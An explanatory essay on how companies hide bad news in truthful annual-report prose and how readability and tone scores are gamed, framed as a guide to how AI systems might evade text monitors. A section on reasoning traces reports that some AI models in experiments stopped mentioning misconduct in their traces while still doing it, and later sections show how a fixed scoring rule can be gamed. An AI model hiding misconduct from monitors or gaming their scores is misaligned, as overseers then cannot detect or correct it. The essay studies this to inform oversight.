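# How companies obscure bad news in their reports, and what this predicts about AI systems evading text monitors

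## Company reports, their readers and the tools that scan them

Corporate disclosure is the information companies publish about their business and finances, mainly for investors and regulators. A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must report truthfully, but its managers write much of the text and decide how readable, upbeat and direct to make it. Researchers have scored the readability of annual reports since at least the 1960s, at first for a few dozen companies at a time and, since the 2000s, for tens of thousands of filings. In much of the later work, they ask whether managers use their freedom over wording to hide bad news.

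AI developers now use software to scan what their models write, including the reasoning that precedes an answer, for signs of misconduct that the answer alone would not reveal. In both company reports and monitored AI text, the writer has something unwelcome to report and chooses the words, while a suspicious reader looks for it. Companies have been in that position for far longer, so we can learn about AI systems from their record even if the comparison holds only in part.

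### The reports and their readers

The central document is the 10-K, the annual report that a US public company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. The report has a fixed series of numbered items, and Item 7 is management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A. The SEC tells investors that management can use this section to tell its story "in its own words". The SEC's staff manual, reproduced in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations (MD&A)*, describes the section as a narrative explanation of the financial statements from management's perspective. It is supposed to cover whatever is material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor's judgement. Companies also file a shorter report every quarter. The SEC has proposed letting them report twice a year instead, but Knowledge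 at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the agency overstates the benefits.

Quarterly results usually come with an earnings call, a conference call in which managers present the numbers and then take questions from analysts. Managers script the opening but not so much their answers, which may reveal something that the lawyers kept out of the filing. SEC staff routinely read call transcripts alongside the MD&A, according to the consultancy Stout, and a company can expect a letter from them if it talks about heavy pricing pressure on the call but reports only a modest fall in revenue in the MD&A.

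Small shareholders, professional analysts, SEC staff and plaintiffs' lawyers all have reasons to read a 10-K, and many software tools scan it. Few people seem to open the document, though. *Textual Analysis in Finance* (Loughran and McDonald, 2020) cites a count of about 28 downloads for the average company's 10-K immediately after filing. That probably understates the readership, since one download by a data vendor can serve many customers. It is still a small number for a document that can run to 76,000 words, as General Electric's did in 2017. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research* (Efretuei and Hussainey, 2023), a review of 126 articles, found that analysts disagree more and forecast less accurately when a report is hard to read. The evidence on small investors is thinner, but it suggests that they fare worse.

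Managers write these reports under legal threat. The chief executive signs a certification, which is filed as an exhibit to the report. Shareholders can sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's anti-fraud rule, if they believe managers inflated the share price by leaving out something material. Enron faced such a suit. A manager reporting a bad year therefore has strong reasons not to lie and fairly strong reasons not to leave out the bad news.

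The law is much less specific about how companies must present this information. In 2003 the SEC issued guidance that encouraged a "layered" MD&A, which, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2004) summarised it, might open with the principal factors and trends and leave the detailed analysis for later. The company still has to decide which factors are principal. The SEC's plain English rules of 1998 are more specific (short sentences, everyday words, active voice, no legal jargon, no double negatives), but their strict requirements apply to parts of the prospectus, the document that offers new shares for sale. Loughran and McDonald report that 10-Ks also changed measurably after the rules took effect. A manager can follow all of these rules and still put a new product on page 2 and a lost customer on page 60.

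### One loss, four announcements

Aldine Pumps, an invented company, lost $12 million last year. Its largest customer cancelled a contract in June and will not return. Aldine wrote down the plant it had built for that customer by $9 million and lost another $5 million on its operations. It also recorded as income $2 million of a $6 million cancellation fee, which the customer will pay over three years.

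Aldine could write that the customer has postponed its orders until spring. This would be a lie, because the managers know the statement is false.

Aldine could write only, "We lost $12 million, most of it from a write-down of one plant." This is true, but a reader would take the loss for a single piece of bad luck, because Aldine has left out the one fact that bears on next year. If that fact is material, omitting it can lead to legal action against the company, just as a lie can.

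Or the company could give two pages to its new valves and then write: "Notwithstanding the addition of several new customers, results reflected the conclusion of an arrangement with a counterparty representing 38 percent of prior-year revenue, renewal of which management does not currently anticipate, together with associated impairment." This sentence includes the customer's departure and its share of revenue, but readers have to get that far and read slowly to notice. This is obfuscation, which means making true but unwelcome information harder to find or understand without stating anything false. Efretuei and Hussainey define it more narrowly, as the use of excessive length or complex words to deter readers. The broader definition is better here because companies can also obscure bad news through its position and cheerful framing, even in short, easy sentences.

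The last version is also hard to read: "We wrote down by $9 million the plant that served our largest customer, which cancelled its contract in June and will not return. Operations lost a further $5 million. Against this we recorded $2 million of a $6 million cancellation fee, the balance of which we will recognise over the next two years." Some shareholders will not follow it. But this complexity is honest, because it comes from the facts, and a simpler paragraph would have to leave some of them out.

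Obfuscation and honest complexity can look much the same to outsiders, which is the most persistent problem in the research. When the first large study linked poor earnings to prose that was hard to read, the accounting scholar Robert Bloomfield objected that bad news may just be harder to describe. Fifteen years later, Efretuei and Hussainey still described separating obfuscation from honest complexity as the field's main challenge.

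One attempt to separate obfuscation from the complexity of the business uses earnings calls. Bushee, Gow and Taylor, whose 2018 study Loughran and McDonald describe, reasoned that analysts have no motive to obscure anything, so the complexity of their questions should reflect the complexity of the business. They used a regression to predict the complexity of managers' speech from that of analysts' questions, and called the predicted part information and the remainder obfuscation. The results gave some support for these labels, since the gap in knowledge between better and worse informed investors tended to be smaller when the information part was larger, and wider when the remainder was larger. The method assumes that analysts do not pick up their style from the managers. If they do, it will count some obfuscation as information. It also can't be applied to annual reports, because a 10-K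 contains no analysts' questions.

### Scoring how hard a text is to read

Researchers who want to compare fifty thousand reports cannot read them, and so they count things. The measure they have used most is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised in the early 1950s to grade school reading material:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

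The result represents the years of formal education a person needs to follow the text on a first reading. *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006), which linked low earnings to harder reports, rates a score of 12 to 14 as ideal, 8 to 10 as childish and 18 or above as unreadable. A typical 10-K scores about 19.

Suppose Aldine drafts this sentence: "Our results for the full year reflect the termination of a significant customer agreement and an associated impairment charge on the plant that served it." It has 25 words. Six of them (termination, significant, customer, agreement, associated, impairment), or 24 percent, have three or more syllables, so the score is 0.4 × (25 + 24) = 19.6. An editor with a target to meet then rewrites it: "Our results for the full year reflect the end of a customer contract. They also reflect an associated impairment charge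 on the plant serving it." The new version also has 25 words, but its two sentences average 12.5 words, and only three of the words, or 12 percent, are long. The score is now 0.4 × (12.5 + 12) = 9.8.

The edit moved the passage from unreadable to childish on Li's scale, but the reader learns nothing more from it. Neither version gives the size of the loss or mentions that the customer is gone for good, and the edit removed "significant", the only hint that the contract mattered.

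The index also makes the opposite error, counting familiar words as complex. Loughran and McDonald, in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, point out that most of the "complex" words in 10-Ks are ordinary business vocabulary, such as company, operations and management, which readers of annual reports understand easily. Kim, Wang and Zhang tried to correct for this in a 2019 paper. They collected 2,028 long words that investors can be expected to know and counted each as if it had two syllables. The average score fell from 19.69, which is rated unreadable, to 12.96, which is rated ideal. Sentence length is a more sensible component of the index, but software has trouble finding where sentences end in a document full of headings and lists, and one program that researchers commonly used gave scores that were systematically too low.

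Checking a result against another formula of the same kind doesn't help much either. Across 165,079 annual reports, the Fog index has a correlation of 0.96 with the Flesch-Kincaid index, which also combines sentence length with syllables. These formulas also ignore the numbers in the text. Siano and Wysocki found that the prevalence of numbers in an MD&A largely accounts for the association between readability and profit that Li reported, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a motive from a Fog score.

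The Bog index is more elaborate. Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, took it from StyleWriter, a commercial editing program that checks for passive verbs, weak verbs, jargon and long sentences, and grades over 200,000 words by familiarity from 0 to 4. They validated the index in controlled experiments and against a change in the rules for prospectuses, and have since posted scores for 10-Ks filed up to 2023. Loughran and McDonald object that the formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see exactly how a score is calculated. They also think the familiarity grades suit financial text poorly. "Approximately" and "generally", which together occur some 31 million times in annual reports, get a middling grade, while the hardest grade goes to words like "alpinist", which appeared in none of the thousands of recent 10-Ks they searched.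 A more basic limitation is that the index measures style, so a report can score as readable even if it buries a loss on page 60.

Loughran and McDonald proposed a blunter measure, the logarithm of the report's file size on the SEC's website. It requires no counting of syllables or sentences, and larger files were associated with more volatile share prices after filing, bigger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts. But Bonsall and colleagues showed that much of the change in file size over time comes from formatting code and embedded documents unrelated to the prose. Loughran and McDonald answer that total file size is easier to measure than the size of the text alone, and that the two are closely correlated. Li used the number of words instead, which avoids the formatting problem, though he noted that a longer report may just disclose more.

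By 2020 Loughran and McDonald had come to doubt the value of measuring the readability of company reports. In their view, the readability of a 10-K mostly reflects how complex the company is, because a firm with many subsidiaries, leases and acquisitions will file a difficult report whoever writes it. No formula based on sentences and syllables can separate this honest complexity from deliberate obscurity.

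### Scoring tone by counting words

Tone, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds, is separate from difficulty, and the standard way to measure it is even simpler. A program calculates what share of a report's words appear on a list of negative words, ignoring their order. The result depends heavily on the list, and finance researchers used to borrow theirs from psychology and sociology, using the negative category of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied that list to 50,115 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2008 and found that 73.8 percent of the negative words it counted are not typically negative in a financial context.

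That percentage is a share of the words counted in the filings, not of the entries on the list. A few very common words account for most of the errors. The Harvard list classes *tax*, *cost*, *capital*, *board*, *liability* and *foreign* as negative, along with *vice*, which in a 10-K is almost always part of the title "vice-president".

Some of these errors only add noise, but others are concentrated in particular industries. Gold and coal companies often use the word "mine", which made up over a quarter of the negative count in Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report. Similarly, "cancer" inflates the count for drug companies and "capital" for banks. A researcher who found that "negative" reports were associated with poor share prices might only have found that mining companies had a bad year.

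To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald compiled every word in the 10-Ks of the period, went through those that occurred in at least 5 percent of the documents, and judged how a company would most likely use each one. They then added inflected forms of the words they chose. The negative list had 2,337 words. Slightly fewer than half were also on their expanded version of the Harvard list, and those that weren't included "restated", "litigation", "misstatement" and "felony". They also drew up five other lists, including one for uncertainty and one for weak modal words such as "could" and "might". The current versions are in the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, which gives the year each word was added or removed and now draws on earnings calls as well as 10-Ks.

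They could have chosen the words that best predicted a fall in the share price. One reason they gave for not doing so is that managers would learn which words lowered the price and avoid them. The words on a long list are harder to avoid. Using a long list was a reasonable precaution but not a sufficient one, since companies with many machine readers used fewer of the listed words after 2011.

Loughran and McDonald sorted the 10-Ks into five groups by their proportion of negative words and compared share returns over the four days from filing. The new list showed a clear pattern of lower returns for more negative reports, while the Harvard list showed no pattern. The effect is visible in averages over thousands of filings but is of little use for judging any single report, since the correlation between the proportion of negative words and the return was −0.021 with the new list and −0.004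 with the Harvard list. Looking only at the MD&A, where managers might be expected to reveal the most, did not help.

Part of the Harvard list's trouble lay in the counting. If every occurrence has equal weight, a handful of frequent words will swamp the rest, and Loughran and McDonald therefore also tried a weighted score. A word that occurs in a document gets the weight

w = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] × log(N / df)

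where tf is the number of times the word occurs in that document, a is the document's average word count, N is the number of 10-Ks and df is the number of 10-Ks that contain the word. The first factor damps repetition, so that ten uses of a word count for much less than ten times one use. The second shrinks words that everybody uses: "loss" appears in more than 90 percent of the filings and gives up more than 90 percent of its weight. With this weighting the two lists generally produced similar results, so the misclassified words matter most to researchers who use simple proportions, as most have done.

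Weighting doesn't account for context, so "felony" counts as negative even in a sentence about an overturned conviction. Positive words are even less reliable, because companies use them to deliver bad news ("did not benefit") or to cushion it. The program catches a negation only if one of six words, such as "not" or "never", appears within the three words before the positive one. The 5 percent threshold also excludes vivid words that companies rarely use, such as "tumble" and "plunge". Since the score doesn't depend on where words appear in the report, Aldine can move the news of its lost customer from the first page to the sixtieth and keep the same score.

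### Reasoning traces and their monitors

An AI model's closest equivalent to an MD&A is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Developers train current models to work through hard problems step by step, and the steps often show an intention or a mistake before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that traces often correlate with the model's high-level reasoning but are not guaranteed to reflect the underlying computation. Traces are most useful when a task is too complex for the model to complete without writing out its reasoning. A harmful act that doesn't require written reasoning may leave no sign in the trace.

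A text monitor is any person or tool that reads text to flag hidden problems or misconduct. For 10-Ks, it may be an analyst or a word list. For reasoning traces, it is usually another AI model that reads the trace, often with a record of the first model's actions, and returns a verdict or score that can stop an action or call in a person. An AI monitor can handle negation, order and context, so the edit that halved Aldine's Fog score should not fool it. But it depends on the trace staying candid. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". In experiments, some AI models have already stopped mentioning misconduct in their traces while continuing to engage in it.

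## Why hiding bad news in truthful text can pay

In 1981, two economists showed that, under some fairly natural assumptions, managers who are allowed to stay silent but not to lie gain nothing by withholding bad news. If readers know that a manager has information, and that anyone with good news would announce it, they will take silence for bad news, so almost every manager does better by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. Anyone who thinks that managers benefit from hiding bad news has to explain why unravelling doesn't happen.

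### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are in a box. He can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards, but he can be vague. If he says a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A vague seller gets the lowest price consistent with his words, so he gains nothing by being vague.

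Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through the reasoning with students whose GPAs are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Each student decides whether to reveal their GPA. Suppose that only those with at least 3.8 do so. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, so the students between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. The next average is about 2.2, and the process continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from revealing.

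The general proof is short. Let P be the value that readers assign to someone who stays silent. Everyone worth more than P speaks, so the silent are those worth P or less, and readers who reason correctly must set

P = E[x | x ≤ P]

where x is a person's true value and E[x | x ≤ P] is the average of x among those worth P or less. But the average of a range of values that stops at P lies below P. The equation can hold only if P is the lowest value possible, and at that point nobody has anything left to hide.

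*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, and described the buyer's attitude as one of "extreme skepticism". Milgrom noted that the result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, as if the salesman could prove that he had reported everything he knew.

In Grossman's model, laws that force sellers to disclose information add nothing to laws against lying. A regulator who believed the model described real companies could abolish the MD&A and rely on prosecuting fraud.

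### What stops the unravelling

One obstacle is the cost of disclosure. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, worked out its effect on companies in 1983. If disclosure costs an amount c, a manager will disclose only if the company is worth at least c more than readers would assume from silence. The company at the threshold T is indifferent, so

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

If revealing a grade is as bad for a student as having a grade 0.1 points lower, for example, everyone below 2.2 stays silent and readers assume that a silent student has a 2.1. Readers still take silence as a sign of a low grade, but the unravelling stops before the students with the lowest grades reveal theirs.

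For companies, the usual cost of disclosing information is that competitors learn it. That is a good reason to keep a profit margin secret, but little reason to hide the loss of a customer to a competitor, who already knows about it. Smith adds that critics often ask why the cost in the model is the same for good and bad news.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use, such as an earnings forecast that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of the answers that came out of this work is that readers may not be sure whether the manager knows anything. Suppose that some students have not received their grades yet and cannot prove it. Silent students are then a mixture of the ungraded, who are average, and the graded who did badly, and the second group can hide among the first.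 With p for the share who have no grade, μ for the average grade and F(T) for the share of grades below T, the threshold is

T = [pμ + (1 − p) F(T) E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)]

If a quarter of the students have no grade, T is 2.67. A third of the students with grades stay silent, and readers assume a grade of 2.67 for each of them, although their average is 2.33. If only one student in a hundred has no grade, about 9 percent of the others can still gain by staying silent, although they gain less.

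Smith thinks this explanation fits drug trials better than earnings, because outsiders cannot observe when trial results arrive, whereas a company always knows something about its earnings. The explanation also fits Aldine badly, because nobody reading a pump maker's annual report doubts that the managers know who their customers are.

Neither explanation fully covers company reports, because both concern silence, and companies often have to disclose bad news. If the loss of its largest customer is material, Aldine must disclose it somewhere in writing, but its managers can still influence how hard the news is to find and understand.

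According to the efficient-market hypothesis, hiding bad news in truthful text should make no difference, because share prices fully reflect all public information. Bloomfield proposed instead, in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* (2002), that the harder a fact is to extract from public data, the less completely prices reflect it.

Suppose an analyst needs two days to work out from Aldine's report that the company has lost 38 percent of its revenue. She can recover the cost of her time only by selling before the price falls. If the price already reflected the loss, she would earn nothing from the work, so nobody would do it, and then the price could not reflect the loss after all. In practice, the price reflects the loss only partly. A few people study the report and trade on what they find, but others trade at the same time for unrelated reasons, so it is hard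 for everyone else to infer the news from the price. Managers can't stop the loss from being public, but they have a good deal of control over how long it takes to find in the report.

Even a perfectly suspicious reader is worse off if their attention is limited. In a variation on his sales model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only k facts, so the salesman reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one he has heard, but he never learns how bad they are. Similarly, if Aldine's readers can absorb only three facts out of ten, Aldine will report the three most favourable, including the new valves.

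### Complex text for the best news and the worst

If readers always treated difficult text as a bad sign, managers with good news would avoid it and obfuscators would have nowhere to hide. But some good news is hard to explain simply. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, built a model around this, in which a manager who must report chooses between three styles of text:

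- Simple text, which everyone can follow but which loses detail. It conveys the news to all investors with probability ρS and otherwise conveys nothing.
- Complex informative text, which gives the full details. Sophisticated investors, who make up a fraction χ of the total, always understand it, and the others never do.
- Obfuscated text, which is complex but padded with irrelevant material. Sophisticated investors extract the news with probability ρO, and the others never do.

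Unsophisticated investors can see that a text is complex but not whether it is informative. The share price is a weighted average of what sophisticated and unsophisticated investors think the shares are worth, and the manager wants it as high as possible. As in Dye's model, some managers have no choice (regulation may dictate their writing style, for instance), which prevents full unravelling.

The styles differ in how strongly the price responds to the news. In one of the paper's illustrations, half the investors are sophisticated, and both ρS and ρO are 0.3. If the news gets worse by a dollar, the expected price falls by 50 cents with complex informative text, by 30 cents with simple text and by 15 cents with obfuscated text. Managers with very good news write complex reports to get the strongest response, and managers with very bad news also write complex reports, but to get the weakest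 response.

Managers with moderately bad news would also like a weak response, but obfuscation carries a penalty. Sophisticated investors who get nothing out of a complex report know that it was not informative, and they suspect the worst. Simple text softens the blow without raising that suspicion. Aghamolla and Smith prove that every equilibrium of the model has this form, with obfuscation for the worst news, simple text in the middle and complex informative text for the best. (An equilibrium is a state in which investors are right on average about what each style means and no manager would gain by switching.)

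If they are right, a chart of complexity against news should be U-shaped, and they found such a pattern in 203,749 quarterly observations of US companies from 1994 to 2019. They measured the news by the share price reaction to the earnings announcement. Companies with very good or very bad reactions had quarterly reports that were harder to read than those of companies in between. The pattern was stronger at companies with more institutional investors, as the model implies, and it remained after they controlled for the complexity of analysts' questions on earnings calls. The effect is small, though. When they sorted the observations into ten groups by price reaction, the groups' average Fog scores were all within about 0.2 points of one another, while the edit to Aldine's one sentence changed its score by almost ten.

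Obfuscation does not benefit managers as a group in this model. Investors are right on average, so a manager who does not yet know the news expects the same price with or without the option to obfuscate. A company that hides bad news gains at the expense of companies with complicated good news, because investors wonder whether that good news is genuine. Some managers with good news respond by explaining less, and investors end up with less information overall.

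### Bertomeu's objection and a simpler model

The model can have two equilibria, and a simple report signals different news in each. One, which Aghamolla and Smith call robust, exists for all the parameter values in the paper. In this equilibrium, only managers with moderately bad news write simply. Even a manager with slightly disappointing news prefers to give the full details in a complex report, so that investors don't assume the news is worse. Simple reports therefore lower the share price on average, and complex reports raise it.

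Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, objects that investors in the studies he cites, including Li's, tend to do the opposite and treat complex reports as the worse sign. The other equilibrium matches this behavior, but it exists only if simple text conveys almost as much to the average investor as complex informative text does, and it disappears as investors become more sophisticated. Bertomeu also criticizes the model for needing five suitably tuned parameters to produce one main insight. The model also relies on a strong assumption, that unsophisticated investors who can't follow a complex report still draw the correct inference from its complexity.

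Aghamolla and Smith's model is a partial answer. It predicts that when most investors cannot follow complex text, good news comes in simple reports and the market reacts negatively to complex ones. An average negative reaction across all companies could therefore hide a positive one at companies with expert shareholders. Researchers would have to measure reactions at those companies separately to settle the matter. For now, the evidence on average reactions favours Bertomeu.

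He replaced the five parameters with one. A company's value, y, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the manager knows it. Readers of a simple report learn only whether y is above or below 0.5. A complex informative report gives y exactly, but readers understand it only with probability q. Otherwise they learn nothing and cannot tell it from an obfuscated report, which nobody understands.

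Nobody volunteers a simple report of below-average news, so managers below 0.5 obfuscate. Managers from 0.5 up to some threshold τ write a simple report, and readers pay the average of that range, (0.5 + τ)/2. Managers above τ explain themselves in full and can expect

q × y + (1 − q) × P₀

where P₀ is the price readers pay for a report they cannot understand. Such a report comes either from one of the obfuscators, who make up half of all companies and are worth 0.25 on average, or from a good company whose explanation failed:

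P₀ = [0.5 × 0.25 + (1 − τ)(1 − q) × (1 + τ)/2] / [0.5 + (1 − τ)(1 − q)]

When q = 0.75, the threshold is 0.667, so a simple report fetches 0.583. The manager at the threshold would get the same from a complex informative report, since 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.583. An incomprehensible report fetches 0.333, but the obfuscators are worth only 0.25 on average, so they gain an average of 0.083.

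Obfuscators gain because one in seven incomprehensible reports comes from a good company. Good companies are worth 0.833 on average but are priced at only 0.708, because a quarter of their explanations fail and readers then take them for probable obfuscators. Their total loss equals the obfuscators' total gain, but there are fewer good companies, so each loses more on average than an obfuscator gains. Companies that issue simple reports are priced, on average, at what they are worth.

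Bertomeu's formula gives the following results for other values of q.

| Chance that readers understand complex informative text (q) | Managers who write simply | Price of a simple report | Price of an incomprehensible report | Average gain from obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.702 | 0.292 | 0.042 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.526 | 0.293 | 0.043 |
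| 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.503 | 0.255 | 0.005 |

Once q reaches 0.75, better readers reduce the gain from hiding, but they eliminate it only if they never fail. At q = 0.9, the gain is still about half of what it is at q = 0.75. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found a similar effect on withholding news. When investors are more likely to be informed, the news has to be worse before a company withholds it.

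Surprisingly, obfuscators gain less from readers who understand 67 percent of complex explanations (the first row) than from readers who understand 75 percent. With the weaker readers, only companies worth more than 0.90 risk a complex explanation, so a report that readers can't understand is hardly ever honest. Obfuscation needs both readers who sometimes fail to understand and honest companies that write difficult text. A modest improvement in reading can therefore help obfuscators at first, because more good companies then risk complex explanations.

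Some of the results depend on Bertomeu's assumption that only managers with above-average news write complex informative reports. In the first example, a manager whose company is worth 0.45 gets only 0.333 and would rather explain the situation in full. If managers with below-average news could write such reports too, some of them would leave the pool, and readers would think worse of those who remained. Bertomeu also points out that both his version and the original treat a company's business as fixed and let managers choose only the prose, whereas real managers also choose transactions that are complicated in themselves.

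Real readers are probably less suspicious than the model's readers. If they treated an incomprehensible report as no news, they would pay 0.5, and the obfuscators would gain 0.25 on average instead of 0.083. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, obfuscation was profitable because readers made systematic mistakes about complex reports.

### When the reader is a scoring rule

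If more bad companies start to write impenetrable prose, the readers Bertomeu describes adjust by paying less for companies that write that way. A word list cannot adjust like this, because it gives the same text the same score whatever the writer's motives. If the list is public, the writer can also test a draft against it.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by scoring well on it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described the problem in 1975 for money supply targets. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, gave it a mathematical form. In the paper's model, someone publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person can then change their features, though doing so takes money or effort. In one example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how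 well a child will do, and parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

For a company, the writer's problem is to choose the edits that maximise

gain from the new score − cost of changing the text

Suppose each negative word Aldine removes from its MD&A is worth $10,000 to its managers through a higher share price. The first removal costs them $500 in drafting time and legal risk, and each one after that costs $500 more than the last as the easy substitutions run out. They will stop at about 20 words, because the 21st would cost $10,500. If more investors adopt the word list and each removal becomes worth $20,000, they will remove about 40.

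*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), by Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, applies this reasoning to prediction models. If costs rise steadily, as in the example, writers change each feature in proportion to the weight the model gives it, so they most distort the features the model relies on most. As a remedy, the paper examines choosing the weights that would predict best after people have reacted to them. The designer has to know what the edits cost to do this.

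If editing were equally easy and beneficial for every company, all of them would remove the same number of negative words and their ranking would not change. A reader could then allow for the editing. But a company with a good year has few negative words to remove, while one with bad news and a large legal department may find them easy to remove. The score then depends partly on the news and partly on how well the company edits. Hardt and colleagues show that someone designing a scoring rule who expects manipulation can often do better with a stricter threshold. This catches some of the manipulators, but honest applicants near the threshold then have to start editing to keep passing.

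Some reactions to a scoring rule are useful. A family that buys books and reads them improves what the school cares about, and a manager who meets a readability target by explaining the loss clearly does what the target was meant to encourage. A revision helps only if a reader who has never heard of the rule learns more from it. The edit that halved Aldine's Fog score fails that test. Aldine's candid sentence, which gives the size of the write-down and admits that the customer will not return, scores 10.9, about a point worse than the edited passage. An editor who cared only about the index would choose the passage that tells shareholders less.

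How a company reacts to a rule depends largely on which edits are easy to make. Swapping one accurate word for another carries little legal risk, so a company that wants a better tone score will change its vocabulary long before it changes the facts it reports. Cao and co-authors found this change in vocabulary at companies whose reports had many machine readers.

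## Do firms with bad news write differently? Evidence from filings

If companies benefit from hiding bad news in difficult text, those with bad news should file reports that are harder to read. On average they do, but the difference is tiny. Researchers have found a larger difference when they looked at bad news that managers could foresee and readers could not, such as a profit that would not last.

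### More than 55,000 annual reports

The early studies of readability were too small to settle much. Of the 32 covered in a 1994 review, only two had samples of more than 100, and the studies that compared readability with profit had conflicting results. Li downloaded every 10-K from 1994 to 2004 that he could match to share price and accounting data. He deleted the headings and tables, then dropped any filing with fewer than 3,000 words remaining, which left 55,719 reports. The average report scored 19.4 on the Fog index and had about 31,000 words. Wall Street Journal editorials from June 2005, which he scored for comparison, averaged 15.2.

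Li then used regressions to compare companies with different earnings that were otherwise similar. He controlled for size, age, growth prospects, mergers, one-off gains and charges, volatility, number of lines of business, industry and year. Together, these explained only 8 percent of the variation in Fog scores.

Less profitable companies wrote foggier reports, and the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences were small. A company at the 25th percentile of earnings scored only about 0.05 points higher than one at the 75th, and loss-making companies scored 0.16 points higher than profitable ones. The standard deviation across all reports was 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss-making company would have a harder report to read than an otherwise similar profitable one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference between them.

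The difference in length was easier to notice. Other things equal, the reports of loss-making companies were about 20 percent longer, though Li called this difference small too. The extra length came more from the notes to the financial statements than from the MD&A. The text was harder to read mainly in the MD&A, where the link between readability and earnings was more than three times as strong as in the whole report.

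The effect on Fog may be small partly because Li fitted a straight line, which would average out the U-shape that Aghamolla and Smith later found. But that U-shape was also shallow.

Li had not expected much from this test, because a 10-K gives the year's earnings in its tables, and unclear prose can hardly hide them. Managers have more to gain by obscuring bad news about the future. Suppose that Aldine's managers had learned a year earlier, while the company was still profitable, that their largest customer was thinking of leaving. Investors would have seen the profit in that year's 10-K without knowing why it would not last.

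To test for this, Li measured earnings persistence, roughly the share of a dollar of this year's profit that recurs next year. Among profitable companies, those with harder-to-read reports had lower persistence. When the Fog score rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th (from 18.44 to 20.16), about five cents less of each dollar of profit carried over to the next year, and about seven cents less to the year after that. A similar increase in accruals, earnings not yet turned into cash, was also associated with about five cents less carrying over to the next year. Accounting researchers had known since 1996 that accruals were a warning sign about future profits, and Fog appeared to be about as informative.

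The results for losses give the theory less support. If managers use difficult text to disguise lasting bad news, reports should be hardest to read when losses are most persistent, as with Aldine's loss this year, which comes from a customer who will not return. Li found no sign of this pattern. Readability also did not predict share returns over the following four years, so investors apparently understood what a hard-to-read report implied about future profits. Li admitted that the benefit to managers of writing this way "remains a puzzle".

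He also counted words that psychologists had linked to lying. In their experiments, liars used fewer words like "I" and fewer words like "except" and "but", yet the MD&As of less profitable companies contained more of both kinds. These companies may not have been lying, or a test designed for one person's story may not work on a document that managers and lawyers write together. Other counts fitted the theory better. Among profitable companies, those that used many words like "because", or wrote a lot in the future tense, had profits that faded sooner.

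### Whether bad news is just harder to explain

In *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, Bloomfield (2008) weighed several explanations for Li's results and read three years of one company's 10-Ks. The main alternative to obfuscation is that bad news is more complicated to explain. In a good year, Aldine can report that sales rose by 6 percent because customers bought more pumps. In a bad year, it has to explain the write-down, the cancellation fee and why it has recorded only a third of that fee so far. Its report will be longer and harder to read even if the managers are trying to be clear.

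This objection is weaker against the finding on persistence, because the companies in that test were reporting profits and had less bad news to explain. Li got the same result using only companies with no one-off gains or charges, and again when comparing each company only with itself over time. The link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was also stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, which are worth more if the share price stays up. This fits with managers having a motive to obscure bad news, but companies that grant many options may also differ in other ways that affect their reports.

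Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*, studied a case where the two explanations make opposite predictions. They looked at companies that had probably used the discretion in accounting rules to nudge their profit above the previous year's, a practice called managing earnings. Suppose Aldine earned $10 million last year and is heading for $9.8 million this year. It decides that its machines will last longer than it used to assume, which lowers the yearly charge for wear and lifts profit to $10.1 million. Aldine now has good news to report, so its MD&A should be simple if text becomes complex only because bad news is hard to explain, but complex if managers write complex text to discourage close reading. Lo and colleagues found that such companies had more complex MD&As.

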